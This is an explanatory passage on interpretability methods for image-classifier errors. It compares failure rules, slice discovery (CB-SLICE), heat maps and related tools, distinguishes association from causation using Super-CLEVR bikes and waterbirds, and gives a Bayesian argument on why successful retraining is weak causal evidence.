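Failure rules also come from analysis done after training. The Vienna group's learners receive descriptions of the images and a record of which ones the detector got wrong, but nothing about the detector's weights or filters. Two detectors that fail on the same images would therefore get the same rules, even if one relied on handlebars and the other on the shape of the frame. In this sense, a failure rule is less directly tied to the network's workings than a heat map is.

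*CB-SLICE* raises a related objection to slice discovery methods that use a separate language model to describe errors. It argues that explanations disconnected from the inference of the model being explained only approximate the source of an error and may be inaccurate. The objection also applies to the Vienna rules, because their facts came from outside the detector.

The paper's experiment with waterbirds and landbirds gives the objection some support. In one slice, the network classified landbirds as waterbirds partly because it wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. A learner with only the true facts could find the rule "landbird on water", but it could not discover that the network had misjudged the birds' size.

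The rules that Collevati and colleagues report describe associations between attributes and errors. Their paper lists "targeted causality" among the method's strengths, but its conclusion mentions causal explanations only as something the rules could lead to.

### What kind of cause a rule can identify

A developer who asks for the cause of an error might want to know any of these things:

- **In the image:** would the detector have labelled the bike correctly if it had faced east?
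- **In the network:** which filters or weights produced the wrong label?
- **In training:** what left the detector with this weakness?

Failure rules most directly describe the image. An association between facing north and errors means that P(wrong | north), the probability of an error among bikes that face north, differs from the probability among other bikes. A causal claim concerns P(wrong | do(north)), the probability of an error if someone turns a bike to face north and changes nothing else. The two probabilities can differ in photographs because attributes tend to occur together, as darkness and blur do in the earlier example.

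In Super-CLEVR the two should be close, because the generator assigns each vehicle's attributes at random. If the detector also failed more often on north-facing utility bikes in fresh scenes, that would be good evidence that direction affects its output. It would not show whether the detector relies on the wheels, the frame or something else hidden from that angle.

The Vienna study also provides evidence about what in training caused the failures, but this evidence comes from the control detectors with broader classes, not from the rules.

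A description of a network's failures can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the network's mechanism. To collect better training data, developers need to know which bikes the detector gets wrong, but not which filters are responsible. They can also test the rule by intervention, for instance by using a generator to change only the bike's direction.

Methods that examine the network also have limits. Grad-CAM uses a linear approximation of the layers after the feature maps, so it may not predict the effect of a large change. The concepts in *CB-SLICE* are closer to the decision, but finding that the network predicted a bird's size incorrectly does not explain why it did.

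### Why a successful repair is weak evidence of cause

Even if retraining on images that match a rule removes the errors, the rule may not have identified their cause. New images of a scarce type can help the network correct its errors whichever feature misled it. For example, 500 scenes with correctly labelled utility bikes would help a detector that confused them with mountain bikes, whether the confusion came from the handlebars, the frame, or having too few examples to learn any reliable feature.

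Bayes' rule shows how little such a result can add:

new odds = old odds × P(result | the rule is right about the cause) / P(result | it is not)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the bikes' direction matters. If the repair has a 95% chance of succeeding when direction matters and a 90% chance when it does not, success raises the developer's estimate only to about 51%. Now suppose the developer turns the bikes and measures the change in errors. If there is an 80% chance of a clear change when direction matters and a 5% chance when it does not, seeing one raises the estimate to about 94%.

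If the developers compare the repair with a suitable control, it is still good evidence that the new data helped. That may be all they need in practice, but they should not use the rule as an explanation of how the network works.

### Which method to use

To audit one decision, developers should start with a heat map or LIME, and use CoReX if the arrangement of parts might matter. A failure rule can also show that the input belongs to a group with a high error rate. That is a reason to have a person check the decision, but it doesn't prove that this output is wrong.

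Someone looking for an unknown weakness should use failure rules or another slice discovery method, because these compare errors with successes across many inputs. They should also inspect heat maps for a sample of correct predictions, in case the network relies on something like copyright text in the images.

Failure rules are the most direct way to specify new training data, once a test on fresh inputs has confirmed their error rates. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that experts could also look for bias in NeSyFOLD's rules and change the training data accordingly. They think the retrained network would probably be less biased, but they report no experiment testing this.

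To locate a fault inside the network, developers need a method with access to its internal state, such as CoReX or *CB-SLICE*. A failure rule can help by selecting images to examine. For example, developers could switch off one filter at a time and check whether the detector labels more north-facing utility bikes correctly. They should run the same test on other vehicles, because switching off a filter changes how the network processes every image. If they use a rule set that imitates the network, they should measure its fidelity on the utility bikes separately, because high overall fidelity could hide poor imitation on such a small group.
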